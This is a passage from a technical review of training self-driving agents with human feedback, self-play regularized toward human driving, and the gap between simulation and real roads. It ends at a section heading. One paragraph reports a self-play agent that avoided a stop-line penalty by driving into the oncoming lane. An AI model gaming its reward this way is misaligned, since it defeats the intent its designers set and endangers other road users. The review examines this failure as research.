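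The researchers then tested three methods with 15 people, aged 22 to 35 and many with technical backgrounds. With real people, words alone did worse than QuickLAP because participants said things like "move to the right lane", which doesn't correspond to any of the car's features. QuickLAP also had a significantly lower error than steering alone, and participants ranked it first overall. They found it easier to understand than steering alone, but ease of use and predictability did not differ significantly. The paper also reports a significant effect on how collaborative the car seemed (p = 0.048), but the published test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.08.

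Participants had to teach the car a driving style that the researchers showed them in advance. The study therefore measured how well people can communicate a given goal, not whether the car learned what they themselves wanted.

### What each channel offers

| Feedback | What the learner receives | Human effort in the studies | Protection from crashes during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | The right action, and a sign that the agent's was wrong | Constant watching, plus driving | The supervisor steps in |
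| Comparison of two drives | Which is better overall | About 10 hours for 2,000 pairs | None |
| Comparison with reasons | Also which qualities mattered | 350 pairs with ticked reasons | None |
| Brain signals | Which situations surprise a driver | Driving sessions with 20 usable participants | None |
| Rating of each action | How good the action was | An hour of driving, plus rating | A person does all the driving |
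| Program-written criticism | The type, time and place of the error | None beyond writing the rules | The agent only plans paths |
| Steering with speech | A better action and what it was for | Five seconds per correction | The person can steer away |

The agents without protection crash only in simulation, where a crash does little harm. The lack of protection matters if training continues on a real road, because a reward model scores crashes but doesn't prevent them. Comparisons are more useful for qualities that are hard to demonstrate, such as whether traffic looks real. Speaking adds little work for a person who is already correcting the steering, and it resolves an ambiguity that would otherwise take many more corrections.

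### Feedback written by a model

Labelling for two driving tasks took ten hours, so there is good reason to have a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, do the judging. General models have not been reliable judges without further training. On the ambiguous pairs of paths in *DriveCritic*, GPT-5 agreed with the human choice 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A rule-based score agreed only 41 per cent of the time, but the researchers had picked scenes where such scores tend to fail. A smaller model they trained for the task reached 76 per cent.

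The judge's 76 per cent agreement with the annotator is slightly below the 78 per cent it would have reached by always choosing the path the human driver actually took. Each test pair included that path, and the annotator preferred it in 912 of the 1,166 pairs. The judge's input did not identify the human's path, but the judge could have learned to recognise human-looking paths without understanding the scene. The training data made this more likely, because the researchers had automatically labelled the human's path as better in more than half of the pairs. When they swapped the order of the two paths, the judge's choice stayed the same in only 82 per cent of pairs.

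The human standard in *DriveCritic* is also narrow, because its main author labelled the whole test set and nobody measured how often a second person would agree. *DriveJudge*, by contrast, credits GPT-4 with the initial choices. Better instructions may help a good deal. With a prompt based on the annotator's guidelines, GPT-5 reached 82 per cent on the pairs that differed only in how far the car got.

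*DriveJudge* tests a simpler judgement, whether a two-second segment of human driving was reasonable. Its data set contains 33,577 human-labelled segments from drives that scored badly on written rules. In the test set, 23 per cent were unreasonable. GPT-5.4's accuracy reached 76.7 per cent at best, the same as it would have scored by calling every segment reasonable. A fairer measure is how often a judge scores a random reasonable segment above a random unreasonable one. GPT-5.4 did so 49 per cent of the time and Gemini 3.1 57 per cent, so neither was much better than chance. These results are from June 2026 and may not hold for newer models.

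The judge developed for *DriveJudge* reached 79 per cent by using a trained vision-language model to decide which rules matter in the scene and ordinary code to measure whether the driving met them. If a car has to leave its lane to pass an obstacle, the model can switch off the lane-keeping rule while the collision check stays on. The model therefore does not have to estimate distances from an image, which such models do poorly.

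A model can provide useful training data even if it is weak at judging which path is best. In *VL-DPO*, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the best of 12 planned paths, and its choices scored 7.30 on human ratings, barely above the 7.23 for the paths to which the planner assigned the highest probability. Yet adding preference pairs from these choices to imitation training produced an agent that scored 8.16, compared with 8.01 when the pairs came from human ratings. Gemini's choices provided 11 pairs per scene, compared with three from human ratings, so the difference may come from the number of pairs rather than better judgement.

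People can also leave most of the work to models. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a language model writes several reward functions for a racing game, and an agent trains on each. A vision-language model compares every pair of agents (45 comparisons for ten agents), and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the results into a ranking. A person then comments on the top-ranked agent, and the comment goes into the prompt for the next round of reward functions. The person's effort hardly grows with the number of agents, but if the model ranks them badly, the person never sees the one they would have preferred.

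## Keeping self-taught agents close to human driving

All the methods so far need a person or program to judge the agent's actions. The main alternative needs only ordinary recordings of human driving. The agent learns by self-play, driving among copies of itself, while a penalty keeps it from drifting too far from how people drive.

### Skilled among copies, unfit among people

Self-play works well for games like chess and Go. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) explains that when one player's gain is the other's loss, a fully converged strategy remains effective against any opponent. But drivers have to coordinate, and several conventions may work equally well. Nobody crashes if everyone keeps left or everyone keeps right, so an agent can't learn which side to choose from a reward for arriving safely.

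Lerer and Peysakhovich trained ten agents to drive in a small grid world, where each agent earned a point for every goal it reached and lost five for hitting another agent. Over 20 training runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. An agent did well in its own group but badly in a group with the opposite convention. The researchers then showed a learning agent 20 moves from the group it was about to join, two by each driver. These moves, combined with self-play, were enough for the agent to learn which side the group drove on. An agent that only imitated the 20 moves drove badly.

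Copies can also drive too close together. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, point out that agents that know the others are copies may leave gaps too small for human comfort and reaction times. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 1.4 metres in the tenth of a second a simulated agent needs to respond, but 14 metres in the second a person might need. A gap of 3 metres could therefore be safe between two copies but dangerous if a person is driving the car behind.

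In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) found unusual conventions in an agent that had driven the equivalent of 57 years on a simulated map of Tartu, Estonia. They set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car behind a stop line on a side road. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way 59 per cent of the time. When the researchers hid the stop lines, the outcome changed in only one encounter. The agent's copies had settled priority in their own way, which would confuse a human driver on either road. The reward had no term for stop lines except at red lights, where it penalised crossing them. The agent sometimes avoided this penalty by driving around the line in the oncoming lane.

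More self-play does not necessarily fix this. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, trained agents for 100 billion steps. The agents caused almost no collisions when driving among copies of themselves, but about ten times as many among cars that followed a simple distance-keeping rule. Longer training did not close the gap.

Designers can also write a more detailed reward and vary the simulated drivers. Distelzweig and colleagues credit this approach with producing robust agents in Gigaflow, a self-play system that gives each driver different reward weights so that the agent meets both reckless and cautious drivers. But Gigaflow needed 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving, and its designers had to choose the reward terms and the range of weights. Sisask and colleagues modelled their reward on Gigaflow's and still got unwanted behaviour at stop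 lines and red lights.

### A penalty for departing from human driving

A model of human driving can supply what the reward leaves out. Researchers first train a behaviour clone on recorded driving and then freeze it. This clone, the anchor, gives a probability for each action in any situation. The agent then trains by self-play to minimise

L(π) = L_reward(π) + λ × average of D_KL(τ ‖ π),

where π is the agent, τ is the anchor and L_reward is the usual reinforcement learning loss, which pushes the agent towards more reward. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. The average covers the situations the agent itself reaches. D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

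D_KL(τ ‖ π) = Σ τ(a | s) log[τ(a | s) / π(a | s)],

summed over the possible actions a in situation s. It is zero when the agent and the anchor give every action the same probability.

Suppose a car at a junction can either wait or pull out in front of an approaching car. The anchor waits 90 per cent of the time and pulls out 10 per cent of the time, while the agent waits 20 per cent and pulls out 80 per cent. The divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. With λ at 0.075, the penalty is 0.086. It falls to 0.028 if the agent pulls out half the time, and to zero if it pulls out as often as the anchor does.

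The agent's final choice also depends on the reward. Suppose pulling out earns 0.05 more reward because the car arrives sooner. Considering this decision on its own, training without the penalty would push the agent towards pulling out every time. With the penalty, the best balance is to pull out 21 per cent of the time. If pulling out instead led to a crash and reduced the reward by a whole point, the agent would do it only 0.7 per cent of the time, far less often than the anchor. The anchor therefore has most influence where the options earn similar rewards, as with the choice of which side of the road to drive on, and the reward can outweigh the anchor where copying it would be dangerous.

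Cornelisse and Vinitsky applied this idea to realistic traffic scenes with Human-Regularized PPO. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They trained their anchor on 30 minutes of human driving (200 nine-second scenes from Waymo's recordings). The agent's only reward was one point for reaching its destination.

Driving among copies of itself in the 200 training scenes, the agent reached its destination 93 per cent of the time and collided 3 per cent of the time. In 10,000 new scenes where the other cars replayed recorded human driving, it arrived 76 per cent of the time and collided 15 per cent of the time. In the same scenes, an agent trained without the penalty arrived 67 per cent of the time and collided 27 per cent of the time. The penalty nearly halved collisions with replayed human traffic, though the agent left the road more often, in 9 per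 cent of drives compared with 7.

### Thirty minutes of human data and 63 years of self-play

The first study was limited to 140 million steps of self-play. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, used a much faster simulator to run 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. They released the paper in June 2026 and revised it in October.

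The anchors were trained on between 10 minutes and 30 hours of driving, all from Waymo's own cars with an expert driver at the wheel, because the recorded paths of surrounding cars are less accurate. The agent earned one point for reaching its destination, lost one for colliding or leaving the road, and got nothing otherwise. The weight λ was 0.075 throughout.

The test used 10,000 new scenes in which all other road users followed their recorded movements. A collision counted as the agent's fault if the other vehicle was in front and the agent was moving towards it. A trip counted as clean if the agent reached its destination without colliding or leaving the road. The comparison included SMART, a leading imitation model of traffic.

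| Training | Human driving used | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Clean trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play with penalty | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Self-play with penalty | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
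| Imitation (SMART) | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 16.8% | 37.9% |
| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

Training on thirty minutes of human driving cut the self-taught agent's at-fault collisions by two-thirds. The agent also caused fewer than half as many as SMART, which had trained on 2,500 times as much human driving. SMART's share of clean trips is low mainly because it often failed to reach the exact destination.

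An anchor can evidently be useful even if it can't drive safely by itself. After training on 30 minutes of data, this anchor completed only 37 per cent of trips cleanly, compared with 97 per cent for the agent that used it as a guide.

However, the penalty hardly changed the share of clean trips, because the agent collided less but left the road more. The human data may be part of the reason. When the researchers replayed the recorded drivers' actions in the simulator, the car left the road in 1.2 per cent of scenes, partly because the simulator rounds each action to a fixed set of values.

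Collisions were also less severe with the penalty. With it, 2 per cent of the agent's at-fault collisions changed its speed by more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 23 per cent without it. The risk of serious injury rises substantially above that level. The published average speed change for self-play alone, 2.1 metres per second, is inconsistent with the published shares, which imply an average of at least 2.5.

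The penalty also slowed the agent, whose average trip took 6.4 seconds, compared with 3.8 without the penalty. Training discounts later rewards by 1 per cent per step, so arriving is worth 0.68 points after 3.8 seconds but only 0.53 after 6.4. An agent trained only to maximise reward therefore gains by rushing. In the videos, Cornelisse and colleagues saw the agent with the penalty keep larger gaps, avoid cutting in and give way at junctions. With the penalty, the agent's realism score rose from 0.68 to 0.725, still below SMART's 0.755.

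### How far the results go

The replay test favours agents that drive like the recorded person, whether or not they can coordinate with others. The recorded traffic moved around that person's car, so an agent that stays near the car's recorded position at each moment will avoid many collisions for that reason alone. The penalty reduced the average distance from that position from 14 metres to 6.

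Cornelisse and colleagues also tested their agents on the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths, among cars that react by the distance-keeping rule. Among these cars, 30 minutes of human data lowered at-fault collisions from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent, but three hours lowered them only to 3.6. Among replayed traffic in the same scenes, 30 minutes lowered them from 4.9 to 2.6 per cent. The benefit is therefore smaller and less certain when the other cars react, although cars following a simple rule don't react exactly as human drivers would.

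The lead over imitation also disappears in these scenes. Cornelisse and colleagues write that their agents keep the same margins over both baselines, but SMART's at-fault rate was 2.7 per cent and their own agent's was 2.6 per cent.

Even the 0.7 per cent rate in the main test is high. Trips last 6.4 seconds, so this is about one at-fault collision every 15 minutes of driving. Some of these collisions may have been unavoidable, since a replayed car can cut in without leaving the agent time to respond.

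The 30 minutes of demonstrations also exclude the 50,000 recorded scenes that supplied the road layouts, starting positions and destinations for self-play. With the same 30 minutes but only ten scenes, the at-fault rate was 14 per cent. Scene data is cheaper to collect than demonstrations, but it still comes from real roads.

### A large imitation model as the anchor

Cornelisse and colleagues found that more demonstrations did not raise their agents' realism score, and they suspected that the quality of the anchor was the limit. *SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) used a much stronger anchor, a version of SMART with extra closed-loop training called CAT-K. The anchor receives the whole scene, while the agent receives only what is within 50 metres.

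SPACeR also reverses the order of the divergence, to D_KL(π ‖ τ). This mainly discourages actions that people rarely take, whereas the original order pushes the agent to give some probability to every action that people commonly take. If people pass an obstacle on the left and right equally often, but the agent always passes on the left, the penalty in the original order is infinite because the agent never passes on the right. In SPACeR's order, it is 0.69 before weighting.

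| Method | Realism score | Collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | 0.710 | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| Human-Regularized PPO | 0.716 | 4.4% | 5.3% |
| SPACeR | 0.741 | 3.6% | 5.6% |
| CAT-K, the anchor | 0.766 | 6% | 9% |

SPACeR made the agent's driving more realistic but not clearly safer, since the self-play methods differed in collisions by no more than the variation between runs. The agent is about 50 times smaller than its anchor and simulates traffic nearly ten times as fast. Its size and speed matter because Chang and colleagues mainly want to use it as realistic traffic for testing other driving agents.

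It is unclear how much the stronger anchor contributed. When Chang and colleagues used a weak anchor with a realism score of 0.64, their agent still reached 0.73, well above Human-Regularized PPO in their comparison. The order of the divergence or the anchor's view of the whole scene may therefore matter more than how well the anchor drives. Another possibility, raised by Cornelisse and colleagues, is that some of the human influence came from pedestrians and cyclists, whose recorded movements were replayed during SPACeR's main training.

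In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), an agent trained by self-play alone in simulated Singapore driving succeeded 99 per cent of the time, but its realism score levelled off between 0.65 and 0.70. The score reached about 0.76 when the agent was trained by imitation before self-play and penalised for departing from the imitated policy.

### Compared with corrective feedback

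Cornelisse and colleagues trained their agent about 37,000 times faster than real time, too fast for anyone to supervise. The penalty works at that speed because the anchor takes the place of a human supervisor. The penalty also doesn't require consistent takeovers, which, as *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) notes, ordinary drivers can't be expected to provide.

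But demonstrations show how people usually drive, not what the agent gets wrong. If the agent has drifted halfway into the oncoming lane, the recordings may contain nothing similar, and the anchor's output is then unreliable. This distribution shift weakens the anchor where the agent most needs help, whereas a takeover would show how a human actually responds.

The agent can also pick up human faults. Cornelisse and Vinitsky found that replaying their recorded drivers' actions took cars off the road more than 12 per cent of the time. Their agent learned not to copy most of these errors because leaving the road ended its chance of a reward, but a stronger penalty for deviating from human driving made it leave the road more often. The reward doesn't protect against faults it doesn't cover. If the recorded drivers habitually follow too closely, the penalty pulls the agent towards doing the same,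 whereas a supervisor could object.

An agent can also learn from its own failures without human help. In self-play, many failures come from waiting too long for a gap. *CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) returns the simulator to a moment before the failure and lets the agent retry in several styles, from cautious to aggressive. It keeps a retry only if the agent completes the trip without causing a new or earlier accident for anyone else, and succeeds again in a second run. The agent then learns to drive that way in its normal style. This improved the agent in all eight kinds of traffic tested, using 1 per cent as much simulated driving as the original training. But the checks cover only completion and accidents, so a retry that forces another driver to brake hard can pass.

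Combining demonstrations with corrections has worked in imitation learning, for example with Mandlekar and colleagues' robot arm. Reinforcement learning for robots can also use both. *UniIntervene* describes HIL-SERL, a system that stores takeovers both with the demonstrations and with the robot's own experience. That design alone does not show how much each source contributes.

For self-play driving, the combination is still mostly a proposal. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), which adapts self-play agents to real camera images, predicts that the most capable agents will also use human data, through either a penalty or later training towards human-like behaviour. Cornelisse and colleagues suggest a final stage of training on difficult human recordings in which the other drivers do not respond to the agent. Neither proposal includes live corrections. Adding takeovers to the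 anchor's training data would give it examples from situations where it now has to extrapolate, but none of these self-play studies tested that.

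## How simulated driving differs from driving on the road

Apart from a few short trials on real cars, nearly all the closed-loop results so far come from simulators. Researchers call the difference between a simulated run and the corresponding real one the reality gap. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, describes two errors this gap can cause. If driving is easier in the simulator than on the road, an agent passes tests that it would fail in a real car, which gives its developers false confidence. If the simulator causes failures that would not happen on the road, these false alarms lead engineers to spend time on faults in the simulator.

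Both errors can also affect training. An agent trained in a forgiving simulator may learn habits that are dangerous on the road, and one trained with false alarms may become needlessly cautious.

A simulator has to imitate sensor readings, the car's response to its controls and the behaviour of other road users, and it can get any of these wrong. A person correcting the agent is also in a different situation than they would be in a real car, which may change the corrections they give.

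### One small car in four test settings

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran the same driving tests in four settings, using a small car with a camera and a depth sensor on indoor tracks:

- **Software only.** The simulator provides both the sensor readings and the car's motion.
- **Vehicle-in-the-loop.** The real car moves, but the agent receives simulated sensor readings. Motion-capture cameras track the car so that the simulator can show the view from the right place.
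- **Mixed reality.** The real car moves, and the agent receives real sensor readings with simulated objects added.
- **Real world.** The car, the sensor readings and the obstacles are all real.

The first of the two agents tested steers directly from camera images and had learned by imitating 50 laps of real driving. The second agent groups depth readings into obstacles, plans a path around them and follows it. Both drove a loop with easy obstacles, the same loop with one obstacle on a bend and another just after it, and a different track in a second room. The table shows how many runs ended in a crash or off the track.

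| Agent and track | Real world | Software only | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, easy loop | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, hard loop | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, second room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 |
| Depth sensor, easy loop | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth sensor, hard loop | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
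| Depth sensor, second room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 |

The simulator overstated the camera agent's risk of failure on the hard loop and understated it in the second room, so no fixed safety margin could correct both errors.

The false alarms came from the simulator's images. The agent still failed every vehicle-in-the-loop run, which used the real car's motion, but the failures disappeared with real images that had simulated obstacles added. On a similarity scale where identical images score 1, the simulator's images scored 0.21 against real ones and the mixed images scored 0.93. The agent had trained on real images, so the simulator's were unfamiliar to it. Most of the agents in earlier sections trained in simulation, so real images would be unfamiliar to them.

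The simulated depth sensor gives ideal readings, so the agent that uses it detects each obstacle in good time. On the real car, obstacles appeared late in the agent's map, and the car sometimes hit them or left the track. When the researchers bypassed the sensor and gave the planner the obstacles' true positions, the real car completed all eight runs. The failures therefore came from sensing, and they did not appear in simulation because the simulated sensor was idealised.

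The simulated car also responded differently to steering. Given the same commands, the real car turned with an average radius of 1.79 metres to the left and 1.14 metres to the right, while the simulated car's radius was 0.98 metres in both directions. The researchers suspect that the simulator's steering was calibrated on right turns. An agent trained in this simulator would learn to turn the wheel too little for left-hand bends and could run the real car off the outside of the track. An agent that keeps checking its position can correct some of this error. The researchers did not trace any of the failures in the table to the car's response.

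Some of the published figures on vehicle response can't be right. The simulated car is reported to have travelled 30 per cent further than the real one in the same three seconds, but at an average speed 70 per cent lower.

The number of runs is also small. If the depth-sensor agent were equally likely to fail in the simulator and on the real car, all four of its failures on the hard loop would happen on the real car about one time in 26. Mixed reality matched the real result in every row, but it needs a real car and a real track, so it can't replace millions of simulated drives. Lambertenghi and colleagues add that using a small car and a simulator without photorealistic images may have exaggerated the gap. They expect similar problems with full-size cars and industrial simulators, but to a different degree.

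### Drivers who never yield and drivers who always do

The same merge can look safe or dangerous depending on how a simulator moves the other cars. Suppose an agent merges onto a motorway just ahead of another car. If that car follows a distance-keeping rule, it brakes as soon as the agent is in front of it. Squeezing in works nearly every time, so the agent learns to do it. On a real motorway, the driver behind may be looking at a phone and not brake in time.

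If the other car replays a recording instead, it never brakes for the agent, which learns to wait for a needlessly large gap.

Real drivers also prevent crashes that an agent would otherwise cause. *World Engine* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a road test in Shanghai in which a car in the next lane began to merge in front of the original agent. The agent did not slow down and even tried to accelerate, so the other driver had to abandon the lane change. A replayed car would have kept merging, and the simulator would probably have recorded a collision.

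Recordings of real driving contain few crashes because people usually react in time to avoid them. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) argues that this distorts world models, simulators that learn from recordings to generate what happens next. If nearly every pedestrian in the training data gets out of the way, the model may generate one who does so even when the agent keeps driving towards them. The researchers trained their own model to represent ordinary and dangerous outcomes without favouring either. They also staged pedestrian crossings with real sensors to test whether the model could help choose the safer action.

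### Correcting an agent from a chair

A person who corrects an agent from a chair at a simulator sees the road but feels no braking or cornering, and a crash cannot hurt them. This could make their corrections later and harsher. They might let the agent get close to a queue of traffic and then brake as hard as possible, because they would not feel the emergency stop as they would in a real car. An agent that copied this would throw its passengers forward on a real road, even if the simulator had modelled the sensors, the car and the traffic perfectly.

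Research on driving simulators distinguishes two standards for realistic behaviour. Absolute validity means that people behave the same in the simulator as on the road, for example by driving at the same speed. Relative validity means only that their behaviour changes in the same way, for example that they slow down on a narrower road in both settings. Relative validity may be enough for comparing two training methods, provided the simulator affects the supervisor's corrections equally in both. It is not enough for teaching an agent how much room to leave a cyclist, because the agent learns the distance itself.

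There is little direct evidence about supervisors. Of the 235 studies in Lambertenghi and colleagues' review, only one compares people's driving in a real vehicle with their driving in virtual reality. The review covers the testing of automated driving, so it would miss most research on simulators built to train or study human drivers. Driving also differs from watching an agent for mistakes.

The way researchers collect corrections can add further differences. CoReVLA's drivers took over in replays of scenes where the agent had already crashed or got stuck, so they had reason to expect trouble, unlike a safety driver after an uneventful hour. Virtual reality also excludes people who get motion sickness, as some of Zhuang and colleagues' participants did.

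Being in the car does not guarantee that a person will correct it in time. Many of the takeovers from Chinese production cars on real roads were late too.

### What scenes rebuilt from real drives repair

Rebuilding recorded scenes with Gaussian splatting reduces the gap between simulated and real sensor data, but it does not make other road users react to the simulated car. In the fleet-takeover study's tests, the other road users only repeated their recorded movements.

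World Engine, a system built by Li, Chen and colleagues, searches recordings for scenes in which the driving agent's planned path would cause a collision or take it off the road, then rebuilds them in simulation. A learned traffic model generates new movements for the other road users, and the researchers can steer it towards dangerous situations such as a car cutting in. The agent then trains in these scenes by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for departing too far from its original driving.

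The researchers tested several versions of this training on rare scenes from nuPlan. A drive counted as a success if the agent went four seconds without colliding or leaving the road. The overall score combined safety with progress and other measures.

| Further training | Success rate | Progress score | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7% | 46.7 | 61.0 |
| Recordings of rare scenes | 73.4% | 51.9 | 62.8 |
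| Replays in rebuilt scenes | 87.2% | 32.5 | 63.2 |
| Agent's own drives in rebuilt scenes | 78.0% | 56.7 | 67.3 |
| The same, with generated traffic | 88.9% | 47.7 | 70.1 |

Training on replays raised the success rate almost as much as the full method did, but it cut the agent's progress by 30 per cent. Part of the gain in success rate may come from hesitation, because a car that barely moves for four seconds seldom hits anything. With generated traffic, the agent became safer and made as much progress as before.

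The researchers chose test scenes in which baseline agents were likely to fail. This probably favours any agent that drives differently from the baselines, but it does not explain the whole improvement, because further training on ordinary recordings lowered the success rate to 69.6 per cent.

*World Engine* also lists problems that rebuilding does not solve. The rebuilt images are least reliable away from the recorded path, which is where an agent is likely to be after a mistake. The traffic model does not yet capture all the ways people interact, especially pedestrians and cyclists. The system can find only the types of failure that appear in its recordings, so unrecorded kinds of danger stay out of the training data. The car's motion still comes from a simplified mathematical model.

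Repeated rounds of training also tended to destabilise the smaller agent, which was tested on nuPlan. The researchers suspect that it lacked the capacity to absorb new corrections without disturbing what it had already learned.

Other researchers add dangers to ordinary recordings. In *CriticalScenes*, Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) rebuilt 53 scenes and tried to insert a threatening road user 1,060 times, finding a feasible path for it in 979 cases. They then trained two agents on examples of how to avoid the collision. Both planned better in dangerous scenes, but how much this helped in closed-loop driving depended on the agent.

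### Altered scenes in the same simulator

Agents can fail in unfamiliar situations even when the sensors, the car and the simulator stay the same. In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) built 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA. One route in each pair contains a standard CARLA scenario. The other has the same road and traffic with one targeted change, such as an animal crossing the road instead of a pedestrian, or a construction cone in the next lane that the agent should ignore.

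All seven learned agents tested did worse on the altered routes. Their success rate fell by an average of 22.8 per cent, or about 15 percentage points. The table shows the four strongest agents and a rule-based driver that reads the simulator's exact state.

| Driver | Standard routes | Altered routes |
|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% |
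| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| Rule-based driver | 97.0% | 95.3% |

The rule-based driver's result shows that nearly all the altered routes can be completed safely, although the researchers had extended its rules to cover them. PlanT 2.0 also receives the exact positions of surrounding objects, so better images would not have helped it, yet it had the largest drop. Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that the agents rely on patterns specific to CARLA and have not learned general concepts such as an obstacle or free road.

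The agents did worst in scenes that required unusual behaviour. In some scenes, lorries, vans or hay bales blocked the whole road, and the agent only had to stop and wait. In one of these, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle in its path and still planned to drive on at full speed. In other scenes, a wall stood across the road, usually printed with a life-size picture of a road. None of the four strongest agents completed these, although all four did almost perfectly on the matching standard routes. A printed road might deceive a camera, but TransFuser++ also has a laser sensor that measures distance.

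These results matter for learning from takeovers because corrected agents often start from the same models, as TakeVLA does with SimLingo. Takeovers collected in standard scenes may leave these weaknesses in place, but *Fail2Drive* can't confirm this because its seven agents do not include TakeAD, CoReVLA or TakeVLA. Gerstenecker and colleagues also don't claim that their results carry over to real roads, which may have fewer printed walls but differ from the simulator in many other ways at once.

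### How often researchers check against real driving

To measure false confidence and false alarms, researchers need matched runs in which the same agent faces the same situation in the simulator and in reality. In Lambertenghi and colleagues' review, 132 of the 235 studies (56 per cent) made some direct or matched comparison between the two. Another 16 had no substantive evaluation, including 15 that proposed a way to reduce the gap between simulation and reality.

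The figure of 132 overstates how many studies tested driving, because it includes comparisons of simulated and recorded camera images. Only 55 studies used a reference that was entirely real, from the road and its users to the sensors and the car's controls. Five of those used recorded data and did no experiments on a physical vehicle or its hardware. Only 34 of the 235 studies measured safety outcomes such as collisions.

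Measuring one part of the gap between simulated and real driving does little to show whether that part changes a test's result. More realistic images may leave the agent's steering unchanged, while a small delay can turn a successful stop into a collision. Only three studies measured sensing, vehicle response, the agent's behaviour and safety together.

Checks against real driving are probably rarer in research on training agents than in the reviewed studies. The reviewers included only studies that address the reality gap and excluded those that simply try to improve an agent. They also left out unpublished industrial tests, which may include many more comparisons with real driving.

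### Taking trained behaviour onto the road

Li, Chen and colleagues applied World Engine to Huawei's driving system and tested the result on public roads. The original agent had learned from about 80,000 hours of real driving. Its further training mixed one million generated clips with five million ordinary clips of real driving.

In simulation, further training reduced the driving agent's collisions by 45.5 per cent in 643 rare scenes where cars cut in. In 10,986 ordinary scenes, collisions with moving objects fell by 13.2 per cent. The researchers then drove about 200 kilometres in Shanghai, following a route of urban motorways twice by day and a route of smaller roads once at night. The retrained agent needed no human intervention, while the original needed one when it failed to slow for a merging car.

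*World Engine* presents this as evidence that the safety improvement carried over to the road, but one intervention is too few to show that. If both agents needed help once every 200 kilometres on average, each would have a 37 per cent chance of finishing the test without help. The new agent handled a similar merge well, but it was a different encounter with a different driver. The test does show that an agent trained partly in rebuilt scenes can drive a production car through a city without obvious new problems.

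*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* uses a simulator, Gigapixel, that shows other road users as plain boxes, lane markings as thin strips and traffic lights as small spheres. These simple shapes make it fast enough for self-play with rendered images. A teacher agent that receives exact positions first trains for 25 billion steps. A second agent then drives among copies of itself, seeing only the rendered images, and learns to plan the paths the teacher would have taken, as in DAgger.

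To move this agent to real images, the researchers freeze the part that plans and retrain only the part that interprets what the camera sees. They pair each real photograph with a drawing of the same scene in boxes and minimise

difference between planned paths + λ‖E_real − E_box‖²,

where E_real and E_box are the network's internal descriptions of the two images and λ sets the weight of the second term. If the descriptions match, the planning part can treat a photograph of a lorry much as it treated a box in the same place.

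In HUGSIM, a simulator built from reconstructions of real scenes, the agent scored 38.5, compared with 35.7 for the same kind of network trained to imitate human driving. A simpler version that plans only one path scored 33.2, compared with 20.7 for its imitation-trained counterpart. Without the term that matches the internal descriptions, the simpler version scored only 18.5, so its advantage over imitation depended on adapting to real images.

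The self-taught agent did worse than the imitating agent in the scenes with the most aggressive traffic, scoring 21.6 against 32.5. It often gave way and got stuck, while the imitating agent tended to drive fast enough to escape. Across the whole test, however, the self-taught agent collided at lower speeds, averaging 2.0 metres per second against the imitating agent's 5.3.

The agent in the study never drove a physical car. The simulator represents objects as boxes and includes no debris, rain or glare. During training, pedestrians and cyclists replayed their recorded movements. The agent can learn to recognise a pedestrian in a photograph, but it has never practised with one who stops or hurries in response to the car.

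Training on a physical machine avoids the gaps between simulated and real sensing and vehicle response. H-DSAC trained a real vehicle this way on a university campus, and HIL-SERL learns from takeovers on physical robots. Self-play could not be trained this way because it needs decades of driving, but methods that learn from takeovers can be quick enough. PPL and HACO each trained for less than an hour in simulation.

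The difficulty with training on the road is safety. HACO's agent still had collisions while it was learning, even with a person supervising throughout. Hitting a cyclist can't be undone, whereas a robot arm that drops a part can often try again. Kelly and colleagues addressed this for HG-DAgger by using a real car with simulated obstacles and a separate safety driver. The agent had to cope with the real car's steering, but failing to avoid a simulated obstacle could not cause a real collision. However, the agent received the obstacles' positions directly, so the trial did not test whether it could detect them in time.

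## What simulated results say about safety on the road

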